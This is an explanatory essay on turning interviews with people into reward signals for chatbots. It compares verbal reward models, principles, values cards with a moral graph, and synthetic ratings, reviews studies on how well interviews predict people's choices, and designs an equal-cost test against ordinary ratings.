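| Route | What the developer makes from the interview | What judges a new answer |
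|---|---|---|
| Verbal reward model | Nothing new, because it keeps the transcript | A language model that reads the transcript each time |
| Principles or rubrics | "Be frank when the person may need to act on the information" | An AI judge that applies the principle |
| Structured record | A card listing what Marta pays attention to when someone shares their work | An AI judge that looks up the right card for the situation |
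| Synthetic ratings | Thousands of pairs of invented answers, each marked with the one she would probably prefer | An ordinary reward model trained on the pairs |

### Keeping the whole transcript

A verbal reward model initially loses the least information from the interview, because it has all of Marta's conditions, examples and hesitations when it scores an answer. But it has to infer each time which of her remarks are relevant. If a user asks whether to sing at a friend's wedding, the transcript doesn't settle the question, so the model will add its own assumptions.

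Those assumptions depend partly on which language model the developer starts from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open-weight reward models and found that their values differed depending on the language model they were built on. The difference persisted when the researchers varied the source and quantity of the preference data. These were ordinary reward models trained on ratings, but a verbal reward model is also built on a language model. A developer could give the same transcript to two different language models and ask Marta about the cases where their verdicts differ.

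This route also takes a lot of computation. Suppose Marta's transcript has 2,000 words, or about 2,700 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Scoring a million answers would mean reading 2.7 billion tokens of her interview, or 1.35 trillion tokens in total for 500 participants. A 15-word principle would need only about 20 million tokens for the same million answers. Software can store the processed transcript and reuse it, which reduces the computation but doesn't eliminate it.

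### Two loops of dialogue about respect

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built and tested a verbal reward model for individuals. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simulated farm with four orchards, each belonging to a different software agent. One agent earned rewards for picking apples, and participants judged whether it behaved respectfully towards the others.

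A program sorted recordings of the agent into groups of similar behaviour and showed the participant a typical one from each group. The participant said whether the agent was respectful and explained why. A language model then proposed features the participant might be relying on and suggested others to consider. For example, it might propose that the participant cared whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggest also considering whether the agent picked up garbage. Participants whose idea of respect had changed could go back and explain the same recordings again. Blair and colleagues call this the preference construction loop.

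Next came the uncertainty reduction loop. The language model read the whole conversation and estimated how likely it was that the participant would call each new recording respectful or disrespectful. The program measured its uncertainty as:

U = 1 − |p(aligned) − p(misaligned)|

If the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.90. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, U is 0.02. The program asks the participant to explain the recording with the highest U, adds the explanation to the conversation and recalculates U. It repeats these steps until the highest U falls below a set threshold. The finished reward model outputs 1 if "respectful" is the more probable verdict and 0 otherwise.

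U measures only the model's uncertainty, so the program may select recordings on which the participant has no view, and it won't select those the model gets wrong with low uncertainty. To save time, the researchers let each participant go through each loop only once. Seven of the 21 participants revised their first explanations when given the chance.

The second study used the same method with nine people and a different problem, in which a driverless car must stay on course or swerve, and each choice harms different people or animals. In both studies, participants then labelled 50 cases, and the researchers tested the reward models on 20 of them.

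| | Respectful agent (21 people) | Driverless car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the verbal reward model | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on 30 labels from everyone | 48% | 77% |
| Average time for the dialogue | 16.0 minutes | 18.5 minutes |
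| Average time to label 50 cases | 13.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |

Guessing would score about 50% in either study. The farm figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases, so a model can't score well by always giving the more common verdict.

Reflection added 9 percentage points in the first study (95% interval 5 to 13) and 12 in the second (4 to 27). These figures may overstate its benefit, because participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. Several had revised their idea of respect when the system suggested new features, so the model was partly predicting views that the dialogue had helped to form.

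It is also unclear which examples the comparison version used. According to the 2025 paper, they were chosen in the same two ways as the full system's. But *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the same studies, says the comparison version used only what participants had explained before reflecting. If the earlier account is right, the full system also had more examples to learn from.

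### When plain labels did better

In the driverless car study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's labels was 14 points more accurate than the verbal reward model. At the average labelling speed, giving 30 labels would take about seven minutes, less than half the time of the dialogue. In the farm study, the dialogue was 9 points more accurate than the person's own labels but took about twice as long as labelling 30 cases.

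Much of this reversal is probably due to how the researchers described the cases to the networks. For the car, the best network received 26 numbers that already summarised the scenario, so it only had to learn how much each one mattered. A network that learned from pictures of the same scenarios reached 67% with one person's labels, barely better than the dialogue. On the farm, the network had to learn without being told that crossing into another orchard might be disrespectful, which a participant could say in one sentence.

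People also disagreed more about the farm than about the car. Participants mentioned 12 different features of respectful behaviour, and only one pair of people used exactly the same set. Training on everyone's pooled labels therefore did no better than guessing for the farm, while for the car it worked nearly as well as training on each person's labels separately.

Chatbot answers, like the farm, have no ready-made list of relevant features. However, a developer training on labels would start with a language model that already recognises many such features, not with a small untrained network. The verbal reward model ran on GPT-3.5, which is weak by current standards. The missing comparison is between a language model given only a participant's labels and the same model given the conversation as well. Blair and colleagues leave tests on chatbots to future work.

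### Whether a reward model can use what it reads

A long transcript helps only if the reward model uses the relevant part of it. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with profiles from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and work. Each full profile had about 200 statements about the person's values and four about the style of answer they liked, such as warm or brief. Six reward models then predicted which of two chatbot answers the person would prefer.

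The best model was right at most 75% of the time with the full profile, compared with over 99% with only the relevant statements. The second figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly from the relevant statements. The gap still shows that the models failed to use relevant information in the full profile. Newer models would probably do better than these six, which included GPT-4.1 Mini and several models with about 8 billion parameters. An interview about chatbot answers should also contain less irrelevant material than a survey covering most of life.

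When one answer matched the person's values and the other matched their preferred style, the models favoured style by an average of 33 percentage points, unless they were told which to prioritise. This bias remained when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style. For Marta, the models might choose a gently worded answer that hid the diabetes over a blunt one that mentioned it.

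A developer can reduce both problems by selecting the relevant passages before scoring and telling the judge that values come first. But a program that selects passages can leave out an exception. If it retrieves "tell people the truth plainly" and misses the discussion of the poem, the reward model will apply a rule that Marta has already corrected.

### Writing principles and rubrics

A language model can read each transcript once and extract a principle, such as Marta's rule about information that people may need to act on. An AI judge can then use that sentence instead of the whole interview, and anyone can inspect the principle it applies. But the sentence leaves out how sure Marta was, which cases she had in mind and what she would do if another principle conflicted with it.

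Combining principles from many people can make the result vaguer, because the vaguest principles attract the most agreement. In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the American public had proposed and voted on. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticise the results of that process, which included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". A judge can't tell from these principles how to answer someone whose father has dementia. Klingefjord and colleagues also point out that several principles may apply to one answer, with nothing to show which takes priority.

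Rubrics are more exact. A rubric for the blood test could require an answer to mention possible diabetes in its first sentence, recommend a confirming test and avoid alarming language. But Marta discussed only a few requests, and a developer may need rubrics for thousands. A language model would have to write the rest by extrapolating from her reasons, so a precise rubric may contain little that came from her.

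Marta can read a principle in seconds, but her approval is weak evidence that it is right, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often broke rules they had accepted. She could learn more by seeing what the principle implies in new cases. Each rubric also needs to be checked this way, so a full check takes much longer than approving one sentence.

### Values cards

Klingefjord and colleagues, at the Meaning Alignment Institute, designed values cards as a more structured record. Each card has a title, a short summary and a list of what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. The list shows what someone means by a word like "honesty", so two people who both say they value honesty could need different cards. One sample card describes looking for limits in the evidence behind a claim, and another describes noticing how one's words could mislead.

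In the researchers' trial, 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation, talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4. Each participant chose one of three requests to an AI. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose 10-year-old refused to do homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters had used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The chatbot asked participants what an AI should consider when answering the request they chose.

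Many people begin with a rule or slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The chatbot could then ask what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by that value, or what someone they admire for it would pay attention to. It also checked whether each item mattered in itself. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want a place that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy would belong on a card, because being open is just a practical requirement.

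The chatbot then wrote the card, and the participant could edit it until satisfied. In the trial, 97% of people ended up with a card. The whole process, including the judgements described below, took a median of 15 minutes and used about 35,000 tokens per person. For 500 people, that is 17.5 million tokens, far fewer than a verbal reward model would need to read their transcripts a million times.

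The cards leave out political positions by design. Klingefjord and colleagues regard slogans as poor guides to what people care about, and participants who started with a slogan felt as well represented by their cards as everyone else did. But a participant who says that abortion is murder may mean it literally. A card about helping the girl find wise advisers could be accurate and still omit the belief that would decide which answer the participant preferred.

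### Combining many people in a moral graph

A collection of cards doesn't show which one to follow when they conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore asked participants to compare them, and recorded the results in a "moral graph", a network of cards connected by arrows. An arrow from one card to another means that most of the people asked considered the second card's value wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

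Here, one value is "wiser" than another if it clarifies what was really important about the other, or balances it with other important concerns, so that someone who learned to choose by the wiser value would no longer need the other. To explain this, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and answered whether the character had become wiser or chose "not sure."

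The trial produced 85 distinct cards and 100 arrows. Only one small group of arrows formed a cycle, and the researchers ignored those arrows. They then ranked the cards with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. A card scores highly when arrows lead to it from other high-scoring cards.

Suppose three cards apply when someone shares creative work. They recommend praising the person, being frank, and helping the person improve. Thirty people judge frankness wiser than praise, and ten judge help wiser than frankness:

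| Card | Votes as the wiser value | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0 | 18% |
| Frankness | 30 | 34% |
| Help | 10 | 47% |

Frankness wins the vote, but help wins under PageRank's usual settings because it also inherits support from the card it improves on. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a way for expertise to rise in the ranking. In their trial, women who had considered an abortion mentioned "Informed Autonomy" most often. As more judgements came in, that value climbed the PageRank order but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. This result covers only one value. The same property is also a risk, because the ten people who settle the order in the example could be wrong.

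The stories may also influence the judgements. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the character's change seem like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A developer could measure this by showing half the participants a story in which the character changes in the opposite direction. If most people approve of both changes, the arrow reflects how the stories were written rather than which value people consider wiser.

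About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. This supports the graph's legitimacy, but it doesn't test whether a card predicts which chatbot answer its owner would choose. One result gives some reason to doubt that it does. When people picked values that would be wise to apply to their chosen request, they selected cards written for other requests 38.3% of the time and cards written for that request 38.2%. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise to new situations, but the cards could also be agreeable enough to suit almost any situation, in which case they would do little to separate one answer from another.

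A developer could instead keep a verbal reward model for each participant and combine the scores. Suppose answer A gets 0.9 from 80 participants' models and 0.1 from the other 20, while answer B gets 0.7 from all 100. A has the higher average, 0.74, but B is better for the people who are worst off. Blair and colleagues value individual models partly because they make the choice between favoring the average and favoring the worst off explicit. But comparing answers this way requires graded scores that mean the same thing for everyone, and their own model gives only a 1 or a 0.

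### Generating pairwise ratings from an interview

A developer may prefer to keep its existing training software, which takes pairs of answers. To make these pairs from an interview, a language model can write two answers to a request, one that fits the participant's stated values and one that doesn't, and mark the first as preferred. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest a similar method for a moral graph, which is to write an answer for each relevant values card and rank the answers in the same order as the cards.

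Ghate and colleagues made their test pairs in this way from survey statements. GPT-4o wrote answers reflecting opposite sides of a statement, such as support for and opposition to immigration, and then rewrote them in different styles. Human checkers judged 98.6% of a sample valid. The researchers needed clear-cut pairs for a test, but a developer who filtered training data as strictly would remove the close cases, where an interview would be most useful.

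Synthetic ratings discard the most information. Marta's remark that she would "hate to crush him" becomes a preference for one answer, as it would have on a rating form. Soft labels could preserve some of her doubt, but the language model would have to estimate the percentages. One interview can produce a thousand pairs, but they are all evidence from one person. If the language model misinterprets her remarks, the error will recur throughout the data.

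The main advantage is low cost. The developer pays to generate the pairs once and then trains an ordinary reward model, which can score answers without reading any transcripts. The pairs are also easy to check, because Marta can judge a random sample without seeing which answer the program marked. If she agrees with 18 of 20, the true agreement rate is probably between 68% and 99%, so a sample of 20 is enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding but not a small one.

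### Asking participants whether the result is right

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) shows why it can be misleading to ask people whether a summary of their values is correct. Over about a month, 20 young adults chatted casually with a chatbot called Day, whose instructions did not mention values. A language model then extracted topics from the chats, arranged them in a graph of each person's life and inferred their values. Because the chats weren't interviews about values, the model had to infer more than it would from Marta's transcript.

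Afterwards, 18 of the 20 agreed that the graph was accurate. But in a blind comparison of two charts of their values, 15 participants preferred the one based on their own answers to a standard questionnaire over the one based on the model's guesses at those answers. The model's guesses matched the participants' answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on a six-point scale 64% of the time.

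Some errors arose because the model assumed that participants didn't care about subjects they hadn't mentioned. One participant had given national security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading the model's explanation, he began to agree with it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues think the fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer. In a few cases, the participant had made the mistake. One realised from the model's guesses that she had misread some survey questions.

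Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested whether people's corrections improve predictions. Their program described what it had inferred from each of a participant's choices in plain language, such as a liking for emotional films. Some participants could keep or remove each inference, and others could change its strength. The researchers compared the resulting predictions with those of the same program without corrections:

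| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Three of the four gains were statistically significant. The exception was keeping or removing inferences about films, which did not improve accuracy at all. The participants who did this still clearly preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes and rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate.

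Corrections are therefore worth collecting, but a participant's satisfaction can't replace a test on held-out judgements. Marta should first judge some new answers without seeing any predictions, since seeing them may lead her to talk herself into agreeing. The developer can then compare her choices with those predicted from the transcript, principle, card or synthetic ratings, and show her the mismatches.

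### Who trains on interviews?

Klingefjord and colleagues left training on a moral graph to future work, but said they had begun fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's list of projects, *Research Applications*, describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for training an open-source model. A proposal on Manifund, a research funding website, estimated that training a model on a moral graph would take four to six months.

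The Meaning Alignment Institute has since released a small model, *WiseLLama-8B*. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on "an explicit representation of values", using synthetic conversations and direct preference optimisation. It is probably the result of the synthetic project. If so, the institute has trained a model on a moral graph, but a language model generated that graph. *WiseLLama-8B* is not evidence that the 500 interviews can improve a chatbot.

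It is still unclear whether any major developer trains on interview data. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* reports that OpenAI funded the first moral graph with a grant. Ryan Lowe did most of the work on the paper while employed at OpenAI, but neither fact shows that OpenAI used the graph in training. Anthropic plans to use interview responses to improve its models, which could mean training on the transcripts or just using them to decide what to measure.

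## Comparing interviews with ratings at equal cost

A developer deciding whether to pay for interviews like Marta's needs to know whether they predict people's judgements better than ratings that cost the same. The closest experiments don't answer this. Li and colleagues gave questioning and labelling five minutes each, but the labels were about news articles. Blair and colleagues compared dialogues with labels, but the dialogues were about a simulated farm and a driverless car. A direct test on chatbot answers would be simple to run, though some design choices could determine the result in advance.

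### Designing the test

The developer could recruit a few hundred people and have each give an interview and a set of ratings, in random order and some days apart. One copy of a language model then reads a person's transcript, another reads the same person's ratings, and both predict that person's choices between new pairs of answers. With two different models, a better score might come from the model instead of the interview. A third copy should read both sources, since a developer can also split the budget between interviews and ratings.

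The new pairs supply the held-out judgements. The developer should choose them before the interviews begin and keep close copies of them out of both the interviews and the ratings. Participants could judge them two weeks later, when they remember the conversation less clearly. If half the pairs resemble requests that the interview covered and half are about new subjects, the results will also show how far each method generalises.

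Equal cost can mean equal money or equal time, and the difference is large. The half-hour AI interviews in Deng and colleagues' study cost $33.33 each, which would buy about 67 ratings at the 50 cents per rating that Ghafouri and colleagues assume. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) reports paying people $1.80 to compare AI outputs in sessions of about 7.5 minutes. At that rate, $14.40 an hour, the price of one interview would pay a rater for 2.3 hours. For the same money, raters would therefore spend more than four times as long as interviewees, mainly because most of the interview's price is a software fee. A developer with a fixed budget should match money. Matching time is better for finding out which method yields more information from an hour of someone's attention, and that comparison will still be useful if the software gets cheaper.

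### Baselines and benchmarks

Suppose the model that read the interviews correctly predicts 74% of the held-out choices. If 75% of people prefer the same answer in each pair, the majority baseline, a program that always predicts the popular answer, will do better without using any information about the individual. For a fair comparison, the program must determine the popular answer from only the other participants' choices.

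Researchers often don't check whether a language model predicts people's answers better than the average answer does. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on using language models to stand in for people. Six compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions, but none of the six reported how accurate the average answer would have been. Ahn and colleagues made that comparison in four public datasets, and the average answer was more accurate than the language model in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The models used demographic facts or survey records, not interviews.

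The majority baseline uses other people's judgements of the same pair, which a developer usually lacks because a chatbot in training writes answers that nobody has rated. The test should therefore also include the same language model with no information about the person, to measure how well it already predicts what people tend to prefer. An interview that beats this uninformed model but not the majority baseline could still be useful for requests without ratings.

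Another check is to give the model the wrong person's transcript. If its accuracy stays the same, it wasn't using anything specific to the individual. Ahn and colleagues ran a similar check by reassigning finished predictions to other participants. The predictions explained 4.4% of how people differed from the average answer before reassignment and at most 0.04% after it, so the models had learned something about individuals, but very little.

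Participants should also judge the held-out pairs twice, because a model can't reliably predict choices that people make at random. Test-retest agreement is a useful benchmark for the model's accuracy, but not a strict upper limit. In the earlier example of raters with mild preferences, test-retest agreement was 68%, but a model that knew every rater's favourites would be right 80% of the time.

Developers should report how much of the gap between the baseline and the retest a method closes, not just its accuracy as a share of test-retest agreement. That share can be high even when the method does worse than the baseline. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, the language model reached 89.0% of people's own retest accuracy, but the baseline of predicting the average answer reached 92.6%.

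### Why quick judgements favour ratings

Ratings have an advantage if the held-out judgements are also quick choices between two answers, because anything that affects how a person clicks will appear in both, including habits the person would not defend.

Suppose that in 20% of pairs, people in a hurry choose the longer answer but would prefer the shorter one after some thought. On a test of quick choices, a model that has learned their considered views perfectly will score 80%, and one that has learned their quick choices perfectly will score 100%. If the test uses considered judgements instead, the two scores swap. We can't tell from either result which model a chatbot should learn from.

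People's earlier answers to a question are very good evidence about their later answers to the same question. Ahn and colleagues separated a person's particular view of each question from their general tendency to give high or low answers. Earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of the stable part of these particular views, while a language model given the person's other survey records captured about 10%. Ratings of similar chatbot answers would fall between the two. The twins in Deng and colleagues' study also improved most when given a person's reaction to a similar advertisement.

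Such a test is still useful to a developer who wants to predict users' quick reactions. But if ratings do better on it, that shows only that they predict other ratings better than interviews do.

### Considered endorsement and satisfaction

The developer could instead test against judgements people make with more time and information. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the term "reflective endorsement" for how far a person still supports what happened when judging it by their later preferences. For the dementia request, the developer could ask the parent, a month after the conversation with the children, whether the chatbot's advice had been good. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the verdict depends on when the developer asks. It may also depend on the advice itself, since someone who has followed a recommendation has a reason to defend it.

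Testing models against people's considered judgements can favour interviews, just as testing them against quick judgements favours ratings. If an interviewer helps people reach those considered judgements, a model trained on interviews will have learned from the same kind of conversation, including any pressure the interviewer applied. It would be fairer to let people reconsider on their own, with both answers and the relevant facts available and no one asking for reasons.

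The developer could also train one chatbot on interviews and another on ratings, then ask people which they prefer to use. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people ranked four models in each of four domains. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well the conversation suited their preferences, how engaging it was, and how likely the model was to know their preferences. All three scores were correlated, most strongly those for suiting preferences and being engaging. People could therefore prefer a chatbot because it is more engaging, even if it reflects their values no better.

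In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, 960 participants compared a standard output with outputs that a program had picked using their earlier choices, and with one it had picked at random. The random pick is a useful control. For interviews, a chatbot trained on a stranger's interview would serve the same purpose. If participants like a chatbot trained on their own interview no more than that one, the interview has not helped to personalise it.

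Satisfaction is closer to a developer's goal than predictive accuracy is, but it is expensive to measure because each method needs its own trained chatbot. Asking people to choose between two chatbots after a few minutes produces another quick judgement, so it would be better to ask them after several weeks of use.

### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

The largest study of predictions from interviews is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised with a newer model. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked 99 scripted questions about their lives and their views on society, plus an average of 82 follow-ups.

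Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they did everything except the interview again. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers from different information about them:

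| Source of the prediction | Correct survey answers | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
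| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, predictions based on interviews closed half the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Predictions based on demographic facts closed about a twentieth of it. This is good evidence that a language model can learn a lot about a particular person from a conversation.

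The interviews did no better than fixed survey questions, though, and they took much longer. The median participant spent 55 minutes on all the first-round surveys, games and experiments, less than half the length of the interview. At equal time, the survey would probably have done better. But the survey had the advantage of predicting answers from other answers of the same kind, which Park and colleagues call "like predicting like". It did better on questions about attitudes, and the interview on subjects such as work and religion.

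Using both sources added more than three points, so the interviews contained information that the survey lacked. Park and colleagues didn't test whether another two hours of survey questions would have added as much. They paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of other tasks together, so we can't tell from the payments what each method cost.

A shorter interview might be better value. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three-quarters of the gain over predicting the most common answer. A real 24-minute interview might do worse, because the remaining fragments came from a conversation that had covered the person's whole life.

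Simpler statistical methods also did well when other people's answers were available. A standard program based on decision trees matched Claude's best score, 72.6%, without using interviews. It used demographic facts, the person's other survey answers and other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Claude had the harder task because it had not seen anyone's answers to the target questions, but a developer with plenty of ratings often has such answers to use.

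None of the extra information improved predictions of people's choices in the economic games. Those choices were fairly stable, differing by an average of 0.21 between the two occasions, so there was something to predict. But Claude predicted them no more accurately from an interview than from demographic facts. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

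### An hour-long interview and 25 dilemmas

Choosing between two chatbot answers about a family illness is arguably more like resolving a dilemma than answering a question about religion or work. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested interviews on such choices. An AI interviewer asked 46 adults ten main questions about topics such as their fears, their relationships and how they handle conflicts of values, then three to five questions adapted to their replies. Participants typed their answers, which took about an hour.

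They then answered 25 questions about what they would do in difficult situations. One asked how they would respond to a friend who repeatedly cancels plans, and another whether to release a suspect when the evidence is weak. Most questions had three to five possible answers, so guessing would be right only 20% to 33% of the time on these. GPT-5 predicted the answers with the following accuracy:

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
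|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 with no personal information | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with the ten main answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the full interview | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with a summary of the interview | 38.8% |

The order of these scores means little because the differences are well within chance. The uninformed model scored higher than the majority baseline among the first 20 participants (42.7% to 35.8%) but lower among the other 26 (36.5% to 42.6%).

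Those 26 people also answered four fixed follow-up questions. Predictions were right 40.2% of the time with adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with fixed ones, again a difference that could easily be due to chance. This agrees with Deng and colleagues' finding that adaptive interviews predicted no better than fixed questions.

Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions. In 85% of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. A second model put this share at 90.5%. Claude rarely found that GPT-5 had overlooked or misread useful evidence. No person checked either model's labels.

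Claude could see the right answers during this audit, which might have affected its judgement. In a separate audit, it saw only the transcripts and questions. It found relevant evidence in 52% of cases, but most of this was weak, such as a general disposition. Only 9 of 782 cases included an explicit statement by the person about the kind of situation in the question. When the transcript favoured an option, the person had chosen it 35% of the time, while the majority answer was right in 48% of the same cases.

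Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews collect people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. For example, a participant might say that loyalty matters to her without revealing how many cancelled dinners she would forgive. The same transcripts did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types, but those types came from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which is a coarse measure.

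Another possible explanation is that many participants had no settled policy to report. Five pairs of questions posed the same kind of trade-off in different forms, and people took the same side in only 32.6% of these pairs. By the paper's scoring rules, someone answering at random would do so about 29% of the time. People may have had good reasons to treat the two versions differently, so this doesn't prove their answers were arbitrary. But Su and colleagues didn't repeat the questions later, so nobody knows how much of the 60% error any method could have removed.

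### How both results can be true

Park and colleagues found a gain of about ten points over the most common answer, while Su and colleagues found none. Sample size doesn't explain the difference. Su and colleagues had 46 participants, but their 95% interval for the benefit of the full interview runs from −2.4 to +4.1 points, which excludes a ten-point gain. Interview length probably doesn't explain it either, because Park and colleagues still got most of the gain with a fifth of each transcript.

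The more likely reason is that the two studies predicted different things. A life story often reveals whether someone goes to church, trusts institutions or has a boss. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and offered evidence for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Deng and colleagues had warned that some of the gain might come from this kind of overlap in subject matter. The criticism is fair if the aim is to predict unfamiliar decisions, but it also suggests that developers' interviews should cover the subjects on which the model will need to judge.

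Park and colleagues' results support this explanation. With the same people, transcripts and model, the interviews helped with the survey but not with the games. Ahn and colleagues found a similar divide using survey records. The language model captured far more of people's particular views on ten questions about which policies they supported than on 29 questions outside that task, even though people's answers were about equally stable in both sets.

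An interview about Marta's childhood, job and fears would therefore be a poor way to learn how frank a chatbot should be about a poem. An interview about the poem might do better, but neither study tested that kind of interview. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that closely resemble the decisions to be predicted. However, the closer the resemblance, the more the interview becomes a set of ratings with explanations, and the developer then has to show that the explanations are worth paying for.

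### How many people a test needs

Su and colleagues' study was large enough to rule out a big benefit but not a small one. Their 95% interval, which is 6.5 points wide, helps estimate how many people a better test would need. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is 6.5 / 3.92, or about 1.66 points. Multiplying by the square root of 46, the number of people, gives a standard deviation of about 11.2 points in how much the interview helped or hurt each person's predictions.

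To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of two points at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs:

n = (2.8 × 11.2 / 2)² ≈ 250 people

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detecting the gain. Detecting a one-point gain would take four times as many people, or about 1,000. With 46 people, the gain would have to be about 4.6 points to have the same chance of being detected.

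These figures apply when the developer compares two predictions for the same person. If one group gives interviews and another gives ratings, differences in how predictable people are add noise. That design would need about 400 people in each group to detect a two-point difference, by a similar calculation from Su and colleagues' figures. Asking each person more than 25 questions would reduce the required sample sizes somewhat, because with 25, one lucky guess changes a person's accuracy by four points.

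At Deng and colleagues' price, 250 interviews would cost about $8,300, excluding the ratings and held-out judgements. That is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so cost doesn't explain the lack of a decisive test.

### Many people or long interviews

A developer may want to use the data to learn what users want on average, rather than to predict individuals. An interview should then be compared with ratings from many more people at the same cost. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study.

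Suppose people differ in how frank they want a chatbot to be, with a variance of 1 between people. A single rating is a noisy measure of a person's view, with a variance of 4 within each person. If n people each give m independent ratings, the variance of the overall average is:

Variance = (1 + 4 / m) / n

Suppose also that an interview costs as much as 20 ratings and measures a person's view without any error, which is generous. The same budget could then buy any of these:

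| Plan | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| One rating from each of 1,000 people | (1 + 4) / 1,000 = 0.005 |
| 20 ratings from each of 50 people | (1 + 0.2) / 50 = 0.024 |
| 50 error-free interviews | 1 / 50 = 0.02 |

The variance from the thousand ratings is a quarter of the variance from the perfect interviews. The interviews have higher variance because they sample only 50 people, and better questions cannot change that.

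Interviews can still win if the ratings share a bias that averaging can't remove, such as a hurried preference for long answers. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, b, so unbiased interviews win when:

0.005 + b² > 0.02

This requires b to be above about 0.12, or roughly an eighth of the standard deviation between people. Biases of this size seem quite possible, since changing the wording of the reactor request in the PluriHarms data moved the average harm score by 15 points out of 100. But interviewers can introduce biases too. If the interviews have a bias of 0.1, the ratings can have a bias of up to 0.16 and still do as well.

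Shared bias matters more as the budget grows. With ten times the money, the developer could buy 10,000 ratings or 500 interviews, and the interviews would be more accurate if the ratings' bias exceeded about 0.04. A small project therefore gains more from asking many people than from checking whether they are all misreading the question, but the reverse is true for a large project.

The assumed noise in the ratings matters less. In Ahn and colleagues' survey data, 61.2% of the variation around the average answer was stable and 38.8% was noise. With the stable part scaled to 1, the noise is 0.63 instead of the assumed 4. The bias needed for interviews to outperform ratings then rises only from 0.12 to 0.14, because most of the difference between the methods still comes from interviewing so few people.

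Covering several subjects in one interview changes the result more. If the developer has ten unrelated questions, a thousand ratings provide only 100 for each, and the variance rises to 0.05. Fifty interviews that covered all ten without error would keep the variance at 0.02 for each question, so they would be more accurate even if the ratings were unbiased. In this example, the two methods have equal variance at four questions. The interviews' advantage depends on the interviewer asking about each subject, since Su and colleagues' transcripts contained so little about situations that had not come up. It also shrinks if the reward model can generalize from ratings on one subject to another.

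Ratings from a thousand other people soon stop improving predictions of Marta's own choices. They can establish the average view, but using that average to guess hers leaves an expected squared error of 1. One rating from Marta, weighted sensibly against the average, lowers the error to 0.8, and 20 ratings lower it to 0.17. To do as well, an interview that costs as much as 20 ratings has to measure her view on the subject the developer wants to predict at least 20 times as precisely as a single rating does.
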